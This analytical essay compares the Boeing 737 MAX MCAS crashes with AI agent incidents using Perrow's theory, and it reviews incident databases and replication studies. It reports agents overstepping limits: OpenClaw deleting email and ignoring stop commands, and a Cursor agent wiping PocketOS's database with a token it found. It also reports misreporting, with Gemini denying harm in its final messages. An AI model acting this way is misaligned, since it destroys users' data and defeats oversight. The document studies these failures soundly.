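The Ethiopian investigators published their final report in December 2022. They gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and its "unrecoverable activation system". All ten of their contributing factors concern the design of MCAS, its warnings, or what Boeing had told pilots and airlines. They believed the hand wheel would have taken too much force and time to turn.

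The US board disagreed. In comments that Aviation Week dates to March 2022, it accepted that MCAS started the accident but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. It wanted the report to list the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and poor thrust management as causes too. When Ethiopia left the comments out, the NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing them itself. The board also thought that a foreign object had struck the vane, while the Ethiopian investigators considered the vane's damage unexplained.

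France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, also objected. It thought the crew's actions and coordination had contributed to the accident even before MCAS moved the stabilizer, because the pilots had not followed the procedures for an approaching stall or for unreliable airspeed. The BEA's view is harder to discount than the NTSB's, because the NTSB represents the country where Boeing builds its aircraft.

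The dispute is partly about what "recoverable" means. It can mean that some series of actions would have saved the aircraft, or that an ordinary crew could be expected to find those actions in time. The NTSB's argument supports the first meaning. Actions that would save an aircraft may exist even if many crews would miss them, so the argument is compatible with the board's own 2019 report, which found that the pilots' responses on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not match what Boeing had assumed.

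The NRC has a stricter test for when analysts may count on people to correct an error. There must be a way to recover, signs that recovery is needed, someone watching for those signs, and enough time left after they appear. Before the Ethiopian crew cut power to the electric trim, they had a fairly good way to recover, which was to trim fully with the thumb switches and then use the cutout. The stick shaker and the disagreeing instruments made the signs harder to read, but both pilots recognized the trim problem. After the cutout, the way to recover was much worse, and the crew had to find it while both pilots were pulling hard on their columns.

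The American position is therefore more convincing for the first minute after MCAS activated, and the Ethiopian one for most of the time after that. "Unrecoverable" is too strong for the flight as a whole, since MCAS on its own did not stop the crew from trimming fully or pulling back the throttles. The appeal to existing procedures is also a little too simple, because it mattered a great deal whether the crew trimmed before cutting power to the trim motor, and the bulletin presented trimming first only as an option.

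### What three flights cannot separate

The Ethiopian crew had partial information about MCAS and crashed. Neither Lion Air crew had any, and one landed while the other crashed. This counts against the claim that secrecy alone was fatal, but it is not good evidence that disclosure was useless, because the flights differed in other ways. The Ethiopian aircraft was flying fast at takeoff thrust, its vane error was almost three times as large, and its first officer had far less experience than either Lion Air 610 pilot. The crew that landed had a third pilot who helped, or at least could have. The Lion Air aircraft also had a history of faults and repairs that the Ethiopian one did not.

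Only the two Lion Air flights are close to a fair comparison, but neither crew had been told about MCAS, so comparing them cannot show the effect of secrecy. Measuring that effect would require giving many crews the same failure in the same simulator, with MCAS described in the manual for only half of them. The investigators' simulator sessions in December 2018 reproduced the failures and confirmed that the runaway stabilizer procedure worked, but the participants had been briefed on what to do, so the sessions did not show how long an unsuspecting crew would have taken to think of the procedure.

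## Undisclosed authority in AI products and agents

The experiment missing from the MAX evidence is easier to run with AI agents than with airline pilots. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to use and acts on the results. Researchers can run an agent a hundred times on the same task and change a single line of its instructions between runs. Several groups did this in 2026. Their results show what happens when the agent, rather than its user, lacks a piece of information.

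### Who is in the dark

On the MAX, it was mainly pilots who lacked information about MCAS. With an AI system, the user, the company that deploys it, or the agent itself can lack such information.

Users who give an agent access to an inbox or a folder generally know that it can act, but they may not know that a limit on it can lapse. MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, which is a more basic gap. Many users also set up their own agents, so they are partly in Boeing's position as well as the pilot's.

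A company may not know how much its own access tokens allow, even if nobody has hidden that information. (A token is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service instead of a password.) The information may be in a supplier's public documentation, whereas a MAX pilot before November 2018 had almost nowhere to look.

An agent works from its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier commands. If the context doesn't state what a credential gives access to, the agent can find out only by checking. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live site's production database, which the agent's development work also used. MCAS followed a fixed rule, so an agent that doesn't know what its credentials can do is more like the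 pilot, who worked controls whose effects nobody had explained. To its own user, though, the agent may be more like MCAS, because it may have authority the user was never told about.

### Earlier applications of Perrow to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that AI systems meet all of Perrow's criteria for normal accidents and that many may be more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. He treats complexity mostly as opacity, meaning that operators cannot see why a system behaved as it did. Undisclosed authority is a somewhat different problem, because a function can be hidden from users even when its maker fully understands it.

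Maas makes an exception for systems whose outputs people act on slowly. An algorithm that advises on prison sentences may be biased, but courts take time, so someone may spot the error. He recommends reducing either the coupling or the opacity wherever possible, and limiting a system's autonomy or speed outside the settings it was built for. He does not say whether coupling or opacity matters more. He adds that operators may not recognize a near-accident in an opaque system, so they may learn little about future failures from a good record.

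In the same year, Dietterich (2018) argued in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI together have to work as a high-reliability organization, like the crew of an aircraft carrier. His short summary of Perrow mentions complexity and feedback loops but not coupling.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned Perrow's chart into a table for rating the risk of AI systems. They rate a system as catastrophic only if it combines high coupling with complex interactions. They rate tightly coupled systems with linear interactions and loosely coupled systems with complex interactions both as medium risk, so the table doesn't show which property is worse.

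Their list of what people need to intervene is more useful here: a delay between the AI's output and its effect, a system whose state people can observe, operators who are paying attention, and a way to correct the problem. The delay and the means of correction are forms of slack, while the other two concern understanding. (Williams and Yampolskiy define coupling itself by the number and strength of a part's connections, as engineers tend to, and record speed separately.) When the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, they recommend adding a component or procedure for oversight.

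Writers on AI disagree about how much Perrow's two properties matter. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, calls agentic AI complex and tightly coupled and concludes that lawmakers should treat its failures as normal and prepare to stop systems that are already running. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, stress that people usually knew beforehand of the hazards behind famous disasters, including the MAX, but did not act on them for social, political and economic reasons. This applies the "neither" answer to AI, although they also think accidents arise from interactions. They warn that engineers who treat a large model as a single component hide the many parts and human choices inside it.

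*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that applying Perrow to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. This requirement is fair, because calling AI agents complex and tightly coupled in general is about as uninformative as it was for airliners.

### What each view predicts

If interactive complexity is what makes hidden authority dangerous, people and agents do harm because they do not know about some connection in the system. Telling them about it should prevent most of the harm, even if the system stays just as fast. People seldom watch for a connection they have never heard of, so a failure may also go unnoticed for a long time.

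If hidden automation is dangerous because of tight coupling, the harm happens before anyone who understands the function can act. Explaining the function then helps little, while a pause or an undo button protects even people who know nothing about it.

| | If complexity dominates | If coupling dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Informing people or agents, at the same speed | Prevents most harm | Prevents little |
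| Adding pauses and undo, with the same secrecy | Prevents little, because nobody knows what to look for | Prevents most harm |
| Time before anyone notices the harm | Often long | Often short, but still too long |
| What people lack once they notice | An explanation | A way to stop or reverse it |

Some remedies fit both views. A confirmation prompt before deleting the production database slows the system down and also tells the user what is about to happen, so its success would support either view. A silent 48-hour delay before deletion would distinguish them better because it adds time but no information.

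Disclosure can also help before anything goes wrong. A company that learns what a token can do may revoke it months before an agent finds it. The knowledge would then have prevented harm even though the system is very fast. A defender of the coupling view can accept this and deny only that knowledge helps much once a failure has begun.

Finally, people can miss a hazard and still notice the harm it causes. An excessive permission may go unused for a year and then cause damage in seconds. Both views allow for that. Damage that continues for weeks without anyone noticing would favor interactive complexity.

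### The inbox that was too big

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on a Mac mini at her home. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. This had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Fortune (2026), but the agent began deleting mail in her real inbox.

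Yue's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session approaches the limit, the program replaces the older part of the context with a summary. Yue says the summary left out her original instruction.

Reports differ on how much mail she lost. TechBriefly (2026) says more than 200 emails and Fortune says the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent tried to delete emails. Yue was also unsure of the cause. She says in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one.

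If her explanation is right, this is a better example of interactive complexity than MCAS was. Boeing's engineers meant the vane to control the stabilizer, but probably no one meant the size of an inbox to control whether an agent needed permission to delete things. The summary and the instruction were each sensible, but combining them caused the problem. In Perrow's terms, the context is a common-mode connection because its limited space holds both the mail and the rule about it. The problem could not appear in the test inbox, which was too small to trigger compaction, much as Boeing's simulator tests had left out the failed vane.

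Experiments support the mechanism. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the case with an open-weight OpenAI model and told the model not to act on an inbox without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message asked it to continue, without authorizing any deletion, and it deleted mail in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had kept the rule in only 25 sessions. From the paper's counts, the agent deleted mail in 2 of those (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent).

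The researchers then repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. This is the closest thing to a disclosure experiment on the OpenClaw case. Informing the agent prevented more than half of the failures with no loss of speed. Some failures may have remained because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In the session the researchers print, the summary turned a request for suggestions into an instruction to delete promotional mail and spam.

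In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found a larger benefit from keeping the rule in view. Chen gave seven models rules such as a ban on emailing outsiders, had the session compacted, and then asked for something the rule forbade. The models never broke a rule when they had the full context, but they did so 30 percent of the time after compaction. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60 percent of trials when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

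Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in about 1 of 15 trials when it worked from its own summaries and in about 8 of 15 when it worked from a DeepSeek model's. A developer who tested GLM-5.1 only with its own summaries would have thought it safe. The samples are small, but this is the kind of interaction Perrow had in mind.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, applied the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 20 real agent configurations. After one round, 53 percent of the safety rules remained, and after five, 10 percent did. A rule can therefore disappear some time before the agent receives a request the rule would have forbidden, and until then the agent's behavior may show no sign of the loss.

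None of these experiments tested the effect of informing or misinforming a human user. But Chen's work suggests that a user who knew about compaction could protect a rule by putting it in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the program carried over unchanged. Rules placed there did not decay, whereas violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rules were in an ordinary user instruction, like Yue's. Moving that one sentence to the system message would probably have saved the mail.

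Knowledge of compaction was of little use once the deletions had begun. In the screenshot in Willison's post, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, tells the agent at 6:01 not to do it, and tells it to stop at 6:02 and again at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. She understood within about a minute that she had to stop it, but she could not do so from her phone and had to run to the computer.

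Perez distinguishes between the technical means of stopping a system, the authority to stop it, and the evidence that justifies stopping it. Yue had the authority and ample evidence but lacked the means. She tried the ordinary reaction, but it did not interrupt the system, just as pulling back on the column did not for MAX pilots.

Complexity explains why the deletions started, and coupling why they continued. Moving the rule would have been the weaker remedy because it required Yue to know about compaction. If OpenClaw's delete tool had required her to click before it ran, she would have kept her mail even if she knew nothing about compaction, because the safeguard would not have depended on what the agent's context contained.

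### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. PocketOS and the supplier both published accounts.

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives his side in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the service for testing, when it ran into credentials that did not match. To fix this, it deleted a storage volume, using a token it found in an unrelated file to send a single command to Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old.

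Both Crane and the agent lacked information. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes. He says he would never have stored it had he known. The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

That written explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend skepticism about such explanations, citing experiments on people whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated, in which one hemisphere confidently made up reasons for what the other had done. Still, the circumstances are consistent with the agent having guessed. The agent also had a rule against running destructive commands unless asked, which Crane says was part of its setup. So unlike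 Yue's agent, it apparently had the relevant rule but lacked a fact about the world.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account and confirms that the token had the widest access available and that the token creation process did not make the choice of access clear. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment. The disagreement has little bearing on what Crane knew at the time.

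Railway already let anyone who deleted a volume through its website undo the deletion within 48 hours. The same deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, which left no slack for programs, even though they act much faster than people.

Railway had also publicly documented that the command deletes data permanently. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. A Railway employee answers that the deletion is permanent, with no grace period, and quotes the documentation. At least two customers seem to have discovered this by losing data. Adding missing information to the documentation is a weaker remedy than it looks if customers do not read it. The earlier loss also fits what Kroll and colleagues say about hazards that somebody already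 knew about.

Nothing Crane could have learned during those nine seconds would have helped, whereas a MAX pilot could at least trim back after MCAS had acted. Information he could have learned earlier would have been enough to prevent the loss, if he is right about what he would have done with the token. A delay would have protected him even if he is wrong about that, because he noticed the loss quickly and was publicly asking Railway's chief executive for help within ten minutes. Railway responded by extending the 48-hour delay to the programming interface, which adds slack without requiring customers to learn anything.

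Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway had confirmed the data was recovered. Railway keeps separate backups in another location in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, and these survived. In Perrow's terms, they were a buffer by luck, because they were meant for other kinds of failure. The recovery came too late for the rental businesses that had spent Saturday without their reservations.

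PocketOS fits the coupling prediction better than OpenClaw does. The hidden permission explains how the agent could delete the database, but the harm was large because one command could complete the deletion before anyone noticed.

### Two cases with thinner records

A report from September 2026 appears to show the effect of speed even more clearly. In TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer says that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or roughly 470 files a second. No user could have read the file names at that rate, let alone objected to the deletions. But the claim comes from a Reddit post that the developer later deleted. The numbers also don't show what the developer or the agent did not know, so the case can illustrate tight coupling but isn't evidence against complexity.

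There is plenty of testimony about Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, and an interruption to one of the company's cloud services in December 2025, but the witnesses disagree. According to PC Gamer, the Financial Times cited unnamed sources who said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began when the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". One source said that engineers had let it work without intervention and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable".

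Amazon denies that AI caused the interruption and blames an employee's misconfigured access controls. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. No customers contacted Amazon about the problem. According to The Decoder, the company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

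The two sides disagree more about blame than about mechanism. Permissions broader than anyone expected are a form of undisclosed authority, whether a person or an AI agent uses them. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, and says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, thinks agents change the risk because they act faster than people, may misjudge what a command will affect, and tend to carry on after a mistake. Both companies have an interest in their answer, since Amazon was defending its AI tool and Railway was defending its programming interface.

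The 13-hour outage does not settle the classification either, because it does not show how long an engineer had to step in before the deletion. If the engineers left the agent to work alone, they had slack and chose not to use it. That would be the kind of management failure Kroll and colleagues describe, and requiring a second person's approval would probably have prevented the deletion.

### When the user gets a different model

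The cases so far involve sudden, visible losses. AI products can also contain authority that is harder to notice, such as the power to decide which model answers a question.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Perez describes it as Claude Mythos 5 with classifiers placed in front of it. Mythos 5 itself went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The classifiers diverted requests that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Perez cites Anthropic's own release announcement, so the company appears to have disclosed from the first day that this function existed, unlike Boeing with MCAS.

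However, users who have read the announcement still don't know when the function is active. Suppose one of them, a chemist, asks two questions, and one goes to the weaker model. If a notice appears with that answer, the chemist can check it more carefully or ask elsewhere. Without a notice, the chemist cannot tell which answer came from the weaker model, just as a MAX pilot who has read all about MCAS cannot tell whether MCAS or speed trim is turning the trim wheel.

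If the diversion were silent, it would fit the complexity view almost perfectly. The interaction is simple to the engineers who built it but invisible to the chemist who relies on it. There is plenty of slack, since the answer stays on the screen for as long as the chemist likes. A pause would not help, and neither would an undo button, because the chemist has no reason to press it. A one-line notice would solve most of the problem, though it might also help people with bad intentions find where the filter begins.

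A silent diversion would also be much less likely to make the news. Yue and Crane knew within minutes that something had gone badly wrong, and each had a striking story to tell. A user who received a slightly worse answer in June might never find out. Well-known incidents are therefore a biased sample for choosing between the two views. They favor tight coupling because people are more likely to notice and report sudden losses than the slow, hidden failures that complexity predicts.

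## What incident records show

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often automated authority does harm because people lack understanding and how often because they lack time. Researchers published several larger collections of AI failures in 2026, but none sorts incidents by Perrow's dimensions, so their findings have to be matched to his terms. The closest match for tight coupling is a failure that people noticed but could not stop or undo. The closest match for interactive complexity is a failure that nobody noticed, or a power that nobody knew the system had. Both matches are interpretations, and in places they do not fit.

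### Whether anyone could have stopped it

Perez studied stopping using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms. Perez set aside 80 incidents to develop a coding scheme, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code the remaining 1,400. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules fixed in advance and, in the harder cases, by personal judgment. Removing the 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm left 1,213.

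In 972 of these, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. In most of the other 241, an institution stopped it. Companies withdrew products, agencies and courts issued orders, and platforms cut off access. Automatic cutoffs inside the system stopped it in only 32.

The coding also covered whether a stop would have been feasible. Not one of the 1,213 incidents counted as impossible to stop even in principle, but this means less than it seems to, because "in principle" allows for technology that nobody had built. By that standard even the nine-second deletion at PocketOS was stoppable, since Railway could have added a delay. Of the 972 incidents without a stop, 340 had one available that nobody used. In the other 632 a stop was possible but absent, and Perez recorded what was missing:

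| Type of system | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |
| All | 506 | 126 |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. The last column is the study's best evidence for tight coupling. When an agentic system did harm and had no stop mechanism, giving someone the legal power to halt it would seldom have been enough, because someone would first have had to build the mechanism.

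But only 6 of those 30 systems were software agents. Of the rest, 15 were vehicles, 8 were robots and 1 was something else. A car at highway speed leaves little time to react whether a person or software is driving, so the figure may reflect how fast cars move more than anything about AI agents. Perez reports this breakdown as exploratory.

Missing technology also does not always mean missing time. One of Perez's examples is the Tesla that drove under a white trailer in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from a bright sky. On this account, a way to detect the hazard as it arose did not yet exist. The coding counts both a better detector and a better brake as technology, although the detector supplies information and the brake supplies slack.

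The 35 agentic incidents in the table are also fewer than half of those that nobody stopped. Subtracting from Perez's figures gives another 47 in which a stop was available but nobody used it. People may not have known that anything was wrong, may have known but been too slow, or may simply not have acted. The coding does not distinguish these, although the first would support the complexity view and the second the coupling view. Perez gives an example of the third from outside AI. In February 2026 a man became caught at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button.

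Agentic systems were stopped more often than other systems, which seems to count against the coupling view. Thirty-two percent of them were stopped, compared with 23 percent of those that assist a human decision and 18 percent of the rest. If agentic systems leave people less time to intervene, one might expect a smaller share of them to be stopped.

MCAS helps to explain this, because it is in the database too, as Incident 3. It counts as stopped, since the FAA grounded the MAX. The FAA did so three days after the second crash, which protected later passengers but did nothing for the people aboard either aircraft. A fleet can therefore be easy to stop even if each aircraft in it is tightly coupled. (The rule for what counts as a stop is also hard to follow. It excludes withdrawals after the harm is complete, so a security robot that hit a child in a shopping mall counts as never stopped,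 although the mall docked its robots within days. The MAX and an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian count as stopped.)

The two models often disagreed. They gave the same answer in 80 percent of incidents about what had stopped the system, and in 60 percent about whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Kappa understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here, but 0.32 is still weak for the question most relevant to coupling. In 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents, the models disagreed about whether a stop had been available or merely possible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five, so agreement did not guarantee correct coding.

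There is no agreement figure for the distinction between legal and technical gaps, and the labels for autonomy were among the least reliable. A few errors would not reverse the ratio of 30 to 5, but the result covers only 35 incidents, most of them involving machines that move.

### Failures that nobody noticed

A database of public reports will miss most failures that stay hidden. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, avoided part of this problem by closely studying one system, a personal assistant that Wu built around OpenClaw, the same open-source agent that deleted Yue's mail. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses language models from eight providers, and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord.

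Wu collected all 22 incidents from 9 April to 2 June 2026 that reached the live system, went unreported while all the automatic indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full analysis of their causes. They went unreported for between 13 hours and 60 days.

The 13-hour failure is a small case of undisclosed authority. Nobody seems to have told the agent that it could mute itself by writing in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which it was using for notes. After finishing a task, it wrote "task complete" there. Any text in that file made the surrounding software switch on a protocol under which the model answered with a bare acknowledgment if nothing needed attention, and another component removed such acknowledgments before they reached the user. The user received no replies for 13 hours.

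Every component had done what its designer intended. Wu found the same in other incidents and concludes that "no individual failing part was complex" and that the failures arose in combinations of parts. Wu uses "complexity" for the parts and "seams" for the places where they meet, and so attributes the failures to the seams. Perrow calls unexpected interactions between simple parts interactive complexity.

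The 60-day failure had little to do with speed. Backups to an external drive failed because macOS did not give scheduled jobs full access to the disk. macOS also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which were recorded as normal in the diagnosis. Six explanations proved wrong before the cause was found in the system's own log. This was a case of indirect information, as with the valve at Three Mile Island.

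With a correct diagnosis, Wu could have restored the backups on any day of those two months. There was enough slack but no explanation, as the complexity view predicts. In Perrow's chart, the incident belongs with the university, which is complex but loosely coupled.

In another incident, a malformed character caused an error, and a logging mistake put the error messages where a later step expected notes. The model then wrote a confident report about a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, and the assistant sent it out as routine analysis. The pipeline was tightly coupled in the sense that nothing paused the job between the bad character and the finished report. But the harm was a false article on a screen, which a reader could still question.

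Wu's system had 4,286 software tests and 827 automatic checks, but a person reading the output caught roughly 70 percent of the silent failures. Wu also reviewed 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have prevented them. The checks would not have fully caught any of them, and in 12 they missed a kind of failure nobody had thought of. This is close to Perrow's description of a system accident, though on a much smaller scale.

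The repairs complicate the view that hidden authority is a problem of complexity. Wu's repair for the control file was to have the software intercept any attempt by the agent to write there, rather than to explain the file to the agent. The most important change for preventing another invented crisis was to send error messages through a separate channel. Both repairs remove a connection, and they work even if nobody knows the connection existed. If the complexity view is right, disclosure is not the only remedy and may not be the best one.

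Wu selected incidents for being silent, so the long delays are partly a result of the selection and are not evidence that silent failures outnumber fast ones. The incidents all come from one system with one unusually attentive operator. Claude, which helped run the system, also helped analyze the incidents and draft the paper, and no independent coders checked the classification. The study omits failures that were still silent when it ended, so the longest delays may exceed 60 days.

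A broader sample suggests that the pattern extends beyond Wu's computer. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) examines 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from unnamed companies. In 51 percent of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing its health checks. People took an average of 4.2 days to detect such failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

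In the same study, 34 percent of incidents involved a failure that grew as it passed from one component to the next. In eight of ten incidents that began with a slow tool, the whole system lost 60 to 80 percent of its capacity within minutes. So the same kind of system can fail slowly through misunderstanding and quickly through lack of slack. The study is short, and outsiders cannot check the company incidents. Its anecdote about a program that failed because 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 is also doubtful, because standard floating-point arithmetic stores those as the same number.

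### Hidden scope and lack of time

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, come closest to comparing the two views. They sorted 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar repository, into 12 overlapping types of failure between people and agents. They also separated low autonomy, where the user takes part in each contribution the agent makes, from high autonomy, where the agent works alone between points of contact with the user.

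Seven of their types bear on the two views. Four concern hidden scope or missing information, which fits complexity, and three concern failures that people could not stop or undo, which fits coupling. The percentages below come from dividing their counts by the number of incidents at each level of autonomy:

| What went wrong | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
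| The agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
| Authority given for one purpose spread to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| The user could not tell what the agent was doing | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| People could see the failure but had no chance to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
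| An attempt to stop the agent or take over failed | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly repair the harm | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |

Agents overstepped their delegated authority as often in low-autonomy incidents as in high-autonomy ones. The largest difference was that people lacked time to intervene in 1 percent of low-autonomy incidents and 22 percent of high-autonomy ones. This suggests that greater autonomy makes the same overstepping harder to interrupt, which supports the coupling view. But overstepping is still the most common of these failures at high autonomy, and authority that spreads beyond its original purpose is about three times as common there as at low autonomy. Both patterns are also consistent with the view that hidden scope is the main problem.

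Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from such differences, because the counts reflect what journalists and others chose to report. The incidents involving highly autonomous systems are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

The type with 261 incidents is too broad to measure undisclosed authority, because Wang and colleagues deliberately merged cases in which users could not tell what an agent could access with cases in which it did too much. Snapchat's chatbot, which told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, is a fairly clear case of undisclosed authority. The type also includes an image editor that lightened an Asian student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked for a more professional headshot. Those changes were offensive and she had not asked for them, but the problem was not a hidden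 permission.

A failure that happens too fast for anyone to intervene can also hide a lack of knowledge. They give the PocketOS deletion as an example of such a failure, yet they also mention that nothing indicated the token could destroy the database. Classifying the failure by how it ended doesn't show whether better information would have prevented it.

Some of the underlying accounts are thin or disputed, and careful coding cannot settle facts on which the original reports differ. Wang and colleagues say Amazon's Kiro caused an outage, but Amazon denies that it did. They also treat more than 200 of Yue's emails as irreversibly deleted, although accounts of her loss conflict.

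Their explanation of the failures is more useful than their counts. They argue that what a person can do depends on how the agent is set up: how much it completes before involving the user again, whether it involves the user before a consequential step, and whether anyone can reverse the result. All three concern slack. Neither repository records whether a checkpoint gave someone a chance to step in, or how many actions separated the last human input from the harm, which would be a reasonable measure of coupling.

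### What a more detailed registry leaves blank

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) set out to record such mechanisms in *The Agent Incident Registry*. Their catalog contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 involve actual harm. Most of the others are vulnerabilities that researchers reported or attacks they demonstrated.

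The most relevant entries in the catalog are 92 safety failures that, like the MAX crashes, involved no attacker. Of these, 87 led to real harm. The mechanisms include destructive commands and posts that an agent published without instruction. Kumar and colleagues compare the catalog with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and find that every test begins with an attacker. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database because it misunderstood its own permissions.

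At first sight, the registry also supports the coupling view. Among generative systems that acted, the share of records with real harm was 8 percent each for assistants and agents that need approval, 24 percent for semi-autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones.

Much of this comes from how events enter the registry. A researcher who finds a flaw in an assistant may report it before it harms anyone, while a fully autonomous agent more often enters because it has already done damage. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalog the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, and the steep rise disappeared. They do not treat the adjusted figures as reliable estimates, since very few records involve agents that need approval, but the unadjusted figures clearly do not measure the effect of autonomy.

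The fields that would help most are largely empty. The field for the tools an agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. The sources contain too little information about the agent's authority, or about whether anyone could reverse its actions, for Kumar and colleagues to analyze either. Without knowing what an agent could do, nobody can compare that with what its user believed it could do. In 390 records, Kumar and colleagues also could not establish how any safeguard had performed. They disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

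Even complete records would leave out the failures that people prevented. A company that learns what a token can do and revokes it has no incident to report, and a customer who deletes the wrong volume but restores it within Railway's 48 hours probably has none either. Disclosure and slack both leave the fewest records when they work best, so a count of failures cannot show which prevents more harm.

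## What controlled replications show

An incident record can show that an agent deleted a database, but not whether the data would have survived if one thing in the agent's surroundings had been different. To find out, researchers have to run the same task with and without the suspected cause. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline, using a framework they call ROGUE-AI. For nearly all of them, they also made a matched control, a copy of the setting with only the suspected cause removed.

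### From a report to an experiment

AI agents did most of the work. They searched the web and collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, then checked each record against the most detailed source they could open. These checks led to corrections in 76 records. For example, according to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. The agents rebuilt 96 of the 199 incidents that qualified, some in more than one version, for a total of 108 replications.

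Each replication starts from a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and the resulting harm. For a model *M*, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities:

τ*M* = Pr[*h* | do(*H*)] − Pr[*h* | do(¬*H*)]

Here *h* is the harm, *H* is the hazard and ¬*H* is its absence. The "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, instead of comparing places that happen to have it with places that don't. If a model deletes the data in six of ten sessions with the hazard and in one of ten without it, the estimated effect is 0.5.

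The estimate is reliable only if the control is sound. Before any model is tested, a reckless script must cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control. A program also checks that the two versions differ only in the hazard. Then a model from a different vendor than the builder's checks that ordinary work on the task leads to the hazard, and that the builder has not added any rule or pressure that is absent from the report.

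After each session, code checks the remaining files, database rows, payments and sent mail to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would have been unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

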